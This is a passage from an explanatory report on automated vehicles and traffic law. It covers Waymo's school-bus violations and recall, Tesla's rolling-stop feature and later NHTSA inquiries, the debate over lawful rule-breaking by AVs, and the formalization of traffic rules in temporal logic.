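Other signs suggest that the August release was only part of the problem. Waymo's engineers found the defect while analysing "increased rates" of passing buses with the stop arm out, so the cars had probably been doing it at some lower rate before. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the other seven may have been too recent or may not have led to a citation by then, and others may have had a different cause.

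Waymo's onboard check, which tests each proposed trajectory against traffic law, should have been another safeguard. The recall report doesn't mention this check. It may not have included the school bus rule, or it may have relied on the same mistaken judgement that the car was in the way.

### Whether the fix worked

The table combines the dates in the recall report with those from the district and its police.

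| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the affected software, which most of its cars receive in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeds, the first event that Waymo links to the defect |
| October | Waymo's engineers identify the defect |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the fix and tells the Austin district that updates are in place |
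| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix |
| 20 November | The district reports 19 violations, five of them since 5 November |
| 1 December | A Waymo passes an Austin bus while students are boarding |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Further violations in Austin |
| 12 January 2026 | The district's total reaches 24 |

The first event in the table has the same date as the Atlanta incident, but Waymo doesn't say where it happened, and according to NHTSA, the Atlanta car stopped rather than slowing to 5 mph.

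The five violations after 5 November do not prove that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. The later ones are harder to excuse. On 1 December, the car had plenty of time to register the bus's signals. The district's police chief told FOX Business that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car went past (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

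In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours of tests. According to Hafezizadeh, another two or three violations followed. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the district to "collect data on different lighting patterns and different conditions" (The Verge, *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses*, 2026). This suggests that the cars also had trouble recognising the signals. Changing the priority between two goals would not help with that, because the duty to stay put only applies if the software detects that the signals are on.

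Outside experts have offered broader explanations. Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, suspects that Waymo has shifted towards end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate modules and explicit rules. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, also thinks rare situations with their own rules are a likely weakness of such systems, though he does not say this caused the incidents. Either could be right, but the company's only published account, in the recall report, mentions a change in prediction without specifying the kind of model involved.

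### The question to remote assistance

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. In March it published *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives preliminary findings on one violation.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo was coming the other way, on a road with two lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane. Texas law doesn't treat a turn lane as separating the roadways, so the Waymo was required to stop, and it was the first vehicle to do so.

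Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, making six vehicles in total, none of which hit anyone.

The car's software could not determine from its own data whether a predicate in the school bus rule was true, so it relied on the agent's answer, which made the agent part of the test of whether the rule applied. The agent answered that the predicate was false, so the rule did not require the car to stay stopped. A perfect version of the school bus law in the software would have given the same result, because the error was in a fact the rule depended on.

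The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. It also leaves out whether the car may go, which is the decision the answer was needed for. The other cars driving past could also have misled the agent, although the NTSB doesn't suggest that they did.

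After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, Koopman recommended that a car wait for a human to assess the scene before moving. The Waymo did wait, but the human gave it the wrong answer. A car therefore also needs a rule for what to do when a person's answer conflicts with its own evidence. As in the Cruise crash, moving by mistake is much worse than waiting by mistake, so a designer could make the car stay stopped if one person answers "Yes" but move only if more than one person answers "No".

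Before the incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this. In the first question of its December letter, it asked the company to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria either the software or a remote agent could use to decide to pass one. A Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine.

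The incident also makes it harder to judge the recall. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved because its software had determined that it was impeding the bus. If it moved for another reason, the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing the violation. The NTSB is also looking at other incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route, and it has yet to determine a probable cause.

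### Two meanings of "safe"

Waymo's main defence has been that nobody was hurt. Peña said in January that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident it was safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). When Waymo announced the recall, he cited its record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but added that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). According to the recall report, the sensors designed to detect and avoid people kept working while the cars drove past the buses.

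This defence measures safety by collisions and injuries, averaged over all of Waymo's driving and compared with a human benchmark. Waymo's published crash rates show that it does well by this measure. But the pedestrian figure covers all streets at all times of day, so a serious weakness around school buses could exist without changing it much.

The absence of collisions at the buses is also weak evidence, because even reckless passes rarely kill anyone. The Verge cites an NHTSA count of 61 deaths from illegal passing between 2000 and 2023, or about 2.5 a year nationwide. Austin's buses alone record a little over 7,000 illegal passes, apparently in a year. Even if every illegal pass in the country happened in Austin, there would be only one death for roughly every 2,750 passes. Collisions are more common than deaths, but a human driver who illegally passed 24 buses would most likely not kill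 anyone either.

The district measured safety by whether a driver obeyed the rule. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, accepted that Waymo's 24 violations were "a small drop in the bucket" beside the 7,000 or more the district had issued, but said that about 98% of people cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. A fine was enough to change most human drivers' behavior, while Waymo's cars kept breaking the rule after a software update and a recall.

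Comparing Waymo with human drivers depends on whether Waymo counts as one driver or many. Koopman treats it as one, and notes that a person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The cars' shared software supports this view, because a lesson from one violation should apply to every car. But a fleet meets far more school buses than any individual does, so it has far more chances to repeat a violation.

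A rate would give a fairer comparison than raw counts. Waymo's 24 violations were about 0.3% of the district's 7,000, or about 0.7% if the district's figure covers a full year and Waymo's covers half a year. If Waymo's cars made up less than that share of the traffic that met Austin's school buses, they did worse than the average driver. Waymo told Axios that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, while Koopman's rough estimate is that their record was perhaps 10 times worse. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to check either claim.

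The two definitions also lead to different decisions about whether to keep the cars running before a fix is ready. If safety means few injuries overall, taking the cars off the road could make the city less safe, since people would make some of those trips with worse drivers. If it means obeying the school bus law, every day of operation adds violations. Waymo declined to stop operating. The district's police chief told WSMV that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (*Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025).

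Cummings thought the request was easy to meet because it covered only about 45 minutes each morning and afternoon. But the hours in the district's letter add up to more than eight a day, which is much more to ask of a taxi service. Waymo did have options between agreeing and refusing. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or avoiding buses by using the apps that show parents where the buses are.

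### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In its filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says "a majority" occurred after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total is confidential.

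If most of the incidents happened after the fix, the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have had an effect. The affected software was in wide use for only about two months, while almost a year passed between the end of the rollout and the query. Most of the incidents could fall in the longer period even if the cars passed stopped buses much less often after the fix. To determine whether the fix had an effect, NHTSA would again need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered.

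Waymo responds that it has made "significant improvements" and has received no citations since March. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement, because the later incidents could all have happened between November and March. But the lack of citations doesn't establish that the cars have stopped illegally passing school buses, since the buses run much less in the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the pass. Austin has cameras on every bus, but Koopman notes that the reports from Atlanta depended on people catching the cars as they passed. If NHTSA finds that the fix was inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

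## Tesla's rolling stops and the question of lawful rule-breaking

Waymo intended its cars to stay stopped for a school bus, but a software defect let them drive on. Tesla's engineers, by contrast, deliberately programmed cars to go through some stop signs without stopping. Tesla released this "rolling stop" feature in October 2020 in a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which, despite its name, is a driver assistance system that a human must supervise. It recalled the feature in January 2022.

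### Seven conditions for not stopping

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) covers 53,822 cars with the test software. A car could roll through a junction only if all of these conditions held:

1. The feature was on in the car's FSD settings.
2. The junction was an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign.
3. The car was moving at less than 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
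5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby either.
6. The car had a good enough view on its approach.
7. No road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. The speed limit looks odd in miles per hour, probably because the engineers chose a round metric number: it equals 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h.

This is a fairly careful description of what many drivers do at a quiet junction. They slow to a jogging pace, look around and carry on. The designers had turned that habit into predicates, and the software apparently followed them. The "cause" entry in the recall report describes how Tesla designed the feature to work and mentions no malfunction.

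Rolling stops saved little time. A car that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² loses about 1.25 seconds by stopping from 2.5 m/s, plus the time it stands still. To save that time, the car gave up a safeguard that does not depend on its sensors. If the software missed a cyclist, the fifth condition would be met as if the road were empty. A full stop gives the car more time to detect the cyclist and the cyclist more time to react.

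Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, and the day after the second meeting it decided to disable it. In early February, Tesla began sending cars an over-the-air software update that removed the rolling stop. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature, but this is weak evidence of safety because the company did not report how many rolling stops its cars had made.

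### Red lights and supervised drivers

Tesla has removed the rolling stop, but NHTSA has since opened two more inquiries into whether Tesla's software breaks traffic law. One concerns supervised FSD in privately owned cars, and the other robotaxis. The table gives the figures from the start of each inquiry.

| | Rolling stop | Traffic violations | Speeding near schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2022 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
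| System | Supervised FSD | Supervised FSD | Robotaxis with an ADS |
| Vehicles | 53,822 | 2,882,566 | About 1,000 |
| Incidents | Not given | 58 | 4 |
| Crashes | None known | 14 | None |
| Injuries | None known | 23 | None |
| Status | Tesla disabled the feature | Apparently still open | NHTSA is deciding whether to investigate |

The larger inquiry mostly concerns cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists six crashes in which a car entered a junction on red, four of which involved injuries. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped first and then driven on, as Waymo's cars did at school buses. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Nothing NHTSA has published suggests that Tesla designed FSD to run red lights, so these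 incidents look like errors rather than a policy.

Because FSD is a Level 2 system, the human driver remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore asking whether the software acts so unexpectedly that the driver cannot supervise it. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the alleged defect includes both possible traffic violations and inadequate warnings of what the car is about to do. The letter, dated 3 December, puts the number of complaints at 62, up from 44.

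Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) granted an extension after Tesla explained that searching its records for words people might use to describe a traffic violation had returned many unrelated items. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. A further extension gave Tesla until 9 March to deliver crash data, according to Electrek (2026), and NHTSA (2026) later moved the deadline for part of the response to 13 April. The latest published filing, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), is dated 20 March and grants another extension.

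NHTSA's October 2025 count includes no deaths, so it leaves out a July 2025 crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla ran a stop sign and killed the driver of another car. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had reported its driver assistance as engaged. It isn't clear whether the system was FSD or the more basic Autopilot. The crash is no evidence about rolling stops, because Tesla had disabled them more than three years earlier.

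In October 2025, Tesla released another optional profile for more assertive driving, called "Mad Max", with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" profile, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* describes clips of cars in this mode speeding and gliding through stop signs. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode* that NHTSA had asked Tesla for information. The release note does not mention breaking the law, and the clips alone can't establish whether Tesla intended this behaviour.

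### Robotaxis near schools

A driverless car has no supervisor on board to catch a violation. Tesla's Cybercab began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the car has no conventional steering wheel or pedals. Some of Tesla's other robotaxis still carry human safety monitors, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

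On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The evidence is thin so far. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) counts four incidents, which appear to be the petition itself and its three accompanying videos. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that the fleet figure includes registered cars that are not in service. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, and only a grant would start a formal defect investigation.

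If the robotaxis do speed near schools, the cause could be a missed sign, an outdated map or a decision to keep up with traffic. Better perception or mapping would fix the first two. Speeding to keep up with traffic would be a choice, like the rolling stop, and people disagree about whether software should ever make such choices.

### The case for obeying the code

Some road safety groups want a simple rule. PACTS, the British transport safety council, wrote in its *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles* that automated vehicles "should comply with traffic laws".

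In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) defend a version with a narrow exception for emergencies. They argue that the law already contains this exception in the defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, the defence requires that the driver reasonably believed a real and imminent danger threatened significant harm, had no other reasonable way to avoid that harm, and did not intentionally create the danger. The harm avoided must also outweigh the harm caused. Outside such emergencies, D'Amato and colleagues find no clear legal defence for breaking an explicit rule, even one that human drivers routinely ignore.

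They translate this into a procedure for the planner. It uses a "duty of care envelope", the minimum distance that the car owes each road user in the current conditions. When the planner predicts a collision, it works through these steps:

1. Look for a path that avoids the collision, keeps the required distance from everyone and obeys the traffic code.
2. If there is none, give up the required distance from the hazard itself, but from nobody else.
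3. If that fails, consider paths that break the traffic code. The car must still keep its distance from everyone else, and must be able to return to lawful driving or reach a minimal risk condition by the end of the plan.
4. If no path avoids the collision, brake and steer as hard as necessary to reduce it, without endangering anyone else.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the other lane is empty, the car may cross the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car must brake in its own lane, even if it hits the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues accept this result because they do not want software to resolve one person's emergency by endangering another. But the rule also forbids a swerve that would only force the oncoming driver to brake hard, if that driver would come inside the envelope. They therefore warn against making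 the envelope too large, and they consider the RSS following distance larger than the legal duty requires.

The exception also depends on what counts as a collision. D'Amato and colleagues define harm as a collision "independent of severity". Taken literally, this would let a car cross a double yellow line to avoid a plastic bag. Elsewhere they tie the exception to human harm, which would not allow crossing the line for a bag. But then the planner again has to predict which contacts could hurt someone.

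Many apparent breaches are lawful. Texas requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practical", and its highest criminal court has said that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. Some codes let drivers cross into the opposing side of the road to pass an obstruction, and D'Amato and colleagues would let software treat a double-parked car as an obstruction. They want the car to obey explicit rules but, where the law calls for judgement, to use that judgement to keep traffic moving, provided the risk is reasonable.

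They concede that strict obedience may slow traffic down, but argue that a developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with regulators. If automated cars obey the traffic code, lawmakers can change how the cars drive by changing a speed limit, which gives them more control than they have over human drivers. Strict obedience also keeps companies from privately choosing which laws to follow.

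### The case for planned exceptions

An emergency exception does not cover ordinary situations in which a minor breach would be useful. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, argue that ethical models often concentrate on rare dilemmas and neglect routine decisions, such as how to overtake a cyclist.

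The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, began a consultation in 2018, before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. They asked about a "digital highway code", a version of the road rules that software could read, and whether it should ever let automated cars mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. The Law Commission received 178 responses to the consultation as a whole.

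According to *Self driving cars, the law and the nitty-gritty* (2019), by the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 56% of respondents thought it acceptable for a self-driving car to mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass, and 52% accepted it to avoid an accident. Many objected that a car should never do so at speed. IAM RoadSmart would allow it only if the developer had made a full safety case.

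MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) describes a proposal to give automated cars a speeding tolerance similar to the one British police use, which is 10% of the limit plus 2 mph. A car could then drive at up to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph in a 70 mph zone. The argument is that automated cars are more predictable if they drive like the people around them. But the tolerance would need exceptions. For example, it would permit 24 mph in a 20 mph zone outside a school, where keeping up with traffic is a poor reason to go faster.

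Edging through pedestrians drew the strongest objections. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans called the idea "unacceptable", in a response quoted by the Scottish Law Commission, and Professor John Parkin objected that it would imply that vehicles had rights equal to or greater than people's. The main argument in favour came from Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact. He argued that if people learn that a car will always give way, they will step in front of it every time and it will never get anywhere. He concluded that the car must pose a credible threat of hitting them or imposing some other penalty, with "some small probability of doing so formally programmed into the system".

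The penalty in Fox's argument could be milder than a risk of injury. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, suggested increasingly strident alarms or even spraying water ahead of the car. It distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately touching them, which it thought was unlikely ever to be acceptable. Others proposed routing cars away from crowds, or handing control to a human if one was on board.

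Several respondents were more worried about who would choose the exceptions. Transport Systems Catapult, a UK innovation centre, warned that manufacturers might compete on their cars' ethics, for example by "cutting in more aggressively to save time". Fox had spoken informally with a carmaker that was interested in making its cars drive assertively to match its brand. Tesla's "Mad Max" profile, released years later, suggests that the worry was reasonable. Many respondents wanted the government rather than manufacturers to choose the exceptions.

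### Two specifications

D'Amato and colleagues treat traffic law as a constraint that the planner may break only to avoid an imminent collision. Supporters of planned exceptions would add a list of permitted breaches, each with a trigger and a limit, such as "mount the kerb at walking pace if an ambulance needs the space and the pavement is empty". The table applies both approaches to five situations. The consultation's respondents did not agree on a list, so the last column shows what one might contain.

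| Situation | Obey the code except in emergencies | Planned exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A double-parked car blocks the lane beside a solid line | Cross if the code allows it for obstructions | Cross when the other lane is clear |
| An ambulance needs space that only the pavement can provide | Stay off the pavement unless the code allows it | Mount the kerb slowly if nobody is there |
| Traffic is moving slightly above the limit | Keep to the limit | Match traffic up to a fixed tolerance |
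| A pedestrian steps out, and only crossing the line avoids a collision | Cross if this endangers nobody else | Cross if this endangers nobody else |
| The car reaches an empty all-way stop | Stop | Roll through only if the list allows it |

The rolling stop fails under the first approach. A stop sign is an explicit rule, and Tesla let the feature work only when the software detected no relevant traffic or people nearby. There was normally no collision to avoid, and almost no other emergency that could justify breaking the rule.

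The second approach could allow rolling stops, and Tesla's list of conditions is already in the right form. The predictability argument offers some support, since a driver following closely may expect the car ahead to roll. But the case is weaker than in the kerb example, where breaking the rule helps an ambulance get through or prevents a crash. A rolling stop mainly saves the car's occupants a second or two, while other people bear the risk that the software fails to detect them.

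Tesla also chose the exception itself and met NHTSA to discuss it about 15 months after release. Respondents who wanted the government to set such policies would object to that, even if they thought the seven conditions were sensible. Lawmakers could change the rule if they decided that a car with good all-round sensing could safely treat an empty all-way stop as a yield sign. A car built to obey the code could then roll through legally.

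## Writing the traffic code in formal logic

A car built to obey the traffic code needs it in a form that software can check. A predicate such as "the light is red" describes a single moment, but most traffic rules concern order and duration. For example, a driver must stop before going, or keep a distance the whole time. Temporal logic is a formal language for such statements, and researchers have used it for about a decade to rewrite parts of the traffic code.

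### Always, eventually and until

Three operators do most of the work:

- **always P**: P is true at every moment from now on
- **eventually P**: P is true now or at some later moment
- **P until Q**: Q becomes true at some moment, and P is true at every moment before that

Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* that "always" suits safety properties, such as having no collisions, and "eventually" suits goals, such as reaching an exit.

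The basic version, linear temporal logic, can express the order of events but not their duration. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses it to formalize a set of rules for dual carriageways. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "eventually, within 3 seconds".

Signal temporal logic also measures how far a rule is from being broken, with a number called robustness. Each predicate becomes a quantity that is negative when the predicate is false, so "the gap is at least 10 metres" becomes the gap minus 10. "Always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

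Suppose a rule requires a gap of "always at least 10 m" and a car measures gaps of 14, 11 and 13 m. These exceed the minimum by 4, 1 and 3 m. The robustness is the smallest of these margins, so it is 1, and the car kept the rule with 1 m to spare. If the second gap had been 8 m, the robustness would be −2. A planner can use these numbers to choose between two paths that both break a rule. But the standard measure depends only on the worst moment, so a gap of 8 m gets the same score whether it lasts a tenth of a second or a minute. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a measure that also counts how long a violation lasts.

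### The Texas school bus law as a formula

The Texas law on stopped school buses says when a driver must stop and what releases the driver again. A translation might go like this, with the arrow meaning "if … then":

1. Define when the rule applies: duty = approaching AND bus stopped for students AND signals on AND NOT separate roadway.
2. Define what ends it: released = bus moves off OR bus driver signals to go OR signals stop.
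3. Try the simplest rule: always (duty → eventually stopped). A car that drives past the bus and stops at the next red light satisfies this.
4. Add the place: always (duty → (short of the bus until stopped)). The car now has to stop in front of the bus, even if the signals go off before it gets there and the law no longer requires a stop.
5. Replace the ending: always (duty → (short of the bus until released)). The car no longer has to stop if the signals go off first, but while they are on, it can creep towards the bus without ever stopping.
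6. Add two more rules: always (duty AND stopped → (stopped until released)), and always (duty → eventually, within 10 seconds, (stopped OR released)). The first keeps a stopped car from setting off too early, as some of Waymo's cars did, and the second makes a creeping car stop.

The 10 seconds are invented, because the law gives no number.

Two mistakes remain that no human reader of the law would make. The first occurs when the bus driver waves the car on while the lights are still flashing. The car may proceed only while the driver is waving. When the wave ends, the lights are still flashing, so the duty applies again and the car has to stop. The duty therefore needs a condition about the past, such as "the bus driver has not waved the car on since the bus stopped". Temporal logic can express this with the operators "once" and "since".

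The other mistake is in "until", which requires the release to happen eventually. If the bus breaks down with its lights flashing, a car that waits behind it forever violates the formula. The usual fix is a weaker "until", which is also satisfied if the first condition stays true forever.

### Every predicate needs its own definition

The formula is only as clear as the terms in it, and each of them is another everyday concept.

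| Term | What someone has to decide | What the car has to perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Whether it includes a car on a side street facing the side of the bus, or one 5 m away when the signals come on | The position of the bus and the layout of the road |
| Stopped for students | How this differs from stopping at a red light | People near the door, or the bus's usual stops |
| Signals on | How long the lamps must stay dark before the signals have "stopped" | Flashing lamps, in low sun or rain |
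| Separate roadway | Which barriers count (in Texas, a turn lane does not) | The middle of the road, or a correct map |

"Signals on" needs its own temporal formula because each lamp is dark for part of every flash cycle. It could be defined as "a lamp was lit at least once in the last two seconds". If the time window is too short, the software will treat the signals as off between flashes and let the car proceed.

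Even "stopped" has to be defined with a number. Two formalizations of German traffic rules, both described below and largely by the same researchers, treat a vehicle as stopped below 0.01 m/s on motorways and below 0.1 m/s at junctions. The thresholds are above zero to allow for measurement error.

A wrong value for any of these predicates can switch off the duty to stop, as the remote assistant's mistaken "No" did in Austin.

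### Overtaking in a proof assistant

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) divides the work into two parts. "Codification" turns a legal sentence into a formula with undefined terms, which "concretisation" then defines. The paper covers part of the German overtaking law and uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

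| Law, in short | Formula |
|---|---|
| Do not endanger anyone behind when moving left | always (begin overtaking → safe distance to the rear) |
| Return to the right lane as soon as possible | always (start merging ↔ safe to return) |
| Do not obstruct the vehicle you have overtaken | always (finish overtaking → safe distance to the rear) |

The researchers, who included lawyers, defined both "endanger" and "obstruct" in terms of safe distance, based on court decisions and legal commentaries. German courts allow an overtaking driver to make someone behind slow down, as long as that person can do so safely.

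The safe distance has the same basis as in RSS. Rizaldi and colleagues divided the problem into five cases, according to where the rear car would stop. They proved that their checker accepts a distance exactly when no collision would follow. Isabelle then generated a working program from the proven definitions. (The program rounds its numbers, which the proof does not cover.)

The rules were tested on a planned manoeuvre in which a car travelling at 60 km/h overtakes one travelling at 40 km/h. The manoeuvre satisfied every rule except the one requiring the car to return to its lane "as soon as possible". The double arrow in that rule's formula means "if and only if", so the car has to start merging at the exact moment when returning becomes safe. With the test's parameters, a gap of only 1.4 m in front of the slower car counts as safe, because the faster car is pulling away. At constant speed,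 the overtaking car would have that gap after about 4.5 seconds, but the planner started the return at 7.3 seconds. Few people would call that late, and many would object to a driver pulling in 1.4 m ahead of them.

Rizaldi and colleagues also tried a one-way implication, which only forbids merging before it is safe. The manoeuvre satisfies this version, but so does staying in the left lane forever. They suggest that a logic with time limits could express a rule between the two versions.

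### How often human drivers break the formal rules

In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues covered more of the code in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They collected the rules for German motorways from statutes, an international convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then defined the predicates and wrote the formulas.

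They tested the formulas on more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, almost all from drone footage of German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds.

| Rule | One of the thresholds | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 3 seconds to restore it after someone cuts in | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 80 km/h for lorries | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without a reason | 2 m/s² | 94.9% |
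| Do not pass on the right, with exceptions | Less than 20 km/h faster than a slow queue on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not impede traffic | 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed | 99.8% |
| All the rules tested | | 36.6% |

The safe distance is not especially strict, because it assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person. For two cars at 130 km/h, it is about 14 m, far less than driving instructors recommend. It rises to about 46 m when the vehicle ahead is a lorry travelling at 90 km/h. Because the rule must "always" hold, a driver who is inside that distance for even a moment breaks it. A driver who closes in on a lorry just before changing lanes therefore gets the same result as one who tailgates throughout the recording.

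A car that obeyed all these rules would drive differently from nearly two thirds of the recorded vehicles. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that this need not hold up traffic, because automated cars react faster and can safely follow more closely.

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) added rules for junctions. A car may cross the line at a stop sign only if it has stood still within 1 m of the line for 3 seconds. About 90% of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions complied, but this figure overstates compliance at stop signs. An "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the majority of vehicles, which never came to a stop sign, counted as compliant. If a fifth of the vehicles had crossed such a line, half of those would have broken the rule. Some violators rolled through slowly, as Tesla's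 software once did by design, and others stopped on the line or just past it.

The recordings contained no congestion, so by the same effect every vehicle on the motorway complied with the rule about leaving room for an emergency lane in congestion.

### Vague terms

Under German law, a driver without priority may enter a junction only without endangering those who have it. Maierhofer and colleagues turned "not endangering" into three conditions, based on statutes, court decisions and a legal commentary:

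- The car does not make the other vehicle brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m behind it.
- The car is not in the area where their paths cross if the other vehicle will get there within 1 second.
- The car waits at least half a second after the other vehicle has left that area.

The first condition replaces the idea of cause with braking at a short distance. The software checks whether the other vehicle braked close behind the car, but not why, so a driver who brakes there for a cat counts as endangered. "Cause" was also the difficult word in definitions of a crash.

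Another option is to leave borderline cases open. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project in which a carmaker, a law firm and a software company helped to formalise 111 German rules for motorway driving. Each rule has two versions, one that detects when a car has certainly complied and one that detects when it has certainly broken the rule. If the law requires "sufficient" space beside a cyclist, for example, the first version might require 2 m and the second might detect a violation below 1 m, leaving everything in between undecided. This reflects the law's vagueness better than a single threshold, but a planner still has to choose a distance. The cautious choice is a distance that certainly complies, if the road is wide enough.

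Researchers disagree about whether the vagueness of traffic rules is a defect. Maierhofer and colleagues say the rules are imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so on this view a precise rule makes sense. But legislators also use vague words to cover situations they cannot foresee, and better recordings do not help with those.

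In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Prakken examined Dutch traffic law for features that have long made law difficult to model on a computer, including exceptions, conflicts between rules, changes in the rules, the need for common sense, and "open texture". A term has open texture if new cases can always arise that nobody considered when defining it. For example, a one-second threshold that settles every borderline case of two cars crossing paths does not settle whether a car endangers others by stopping beside a loose horse. Adding more thresholds will always leave some cases uncovered.

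### Exceptions

When the law lists exceptions to a rule, the formula can include them. The German rule against driving faster than traffic on the left has exceptions for slow queues, for lanes separated by a broad line and for access ramps, and the motorway formula includes all three. The junction rule for red lights exempts drivers turning right at a green arrow sign.

Many exceptions are unlisted and arise because two rules conflict, as when a broken-down van blocks a lane beside a solid line. Halder and colleagues think that writing down every combination in advance is often intractable, so the car needs a way to resolve conflicts as they occur.

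### Rulebooks

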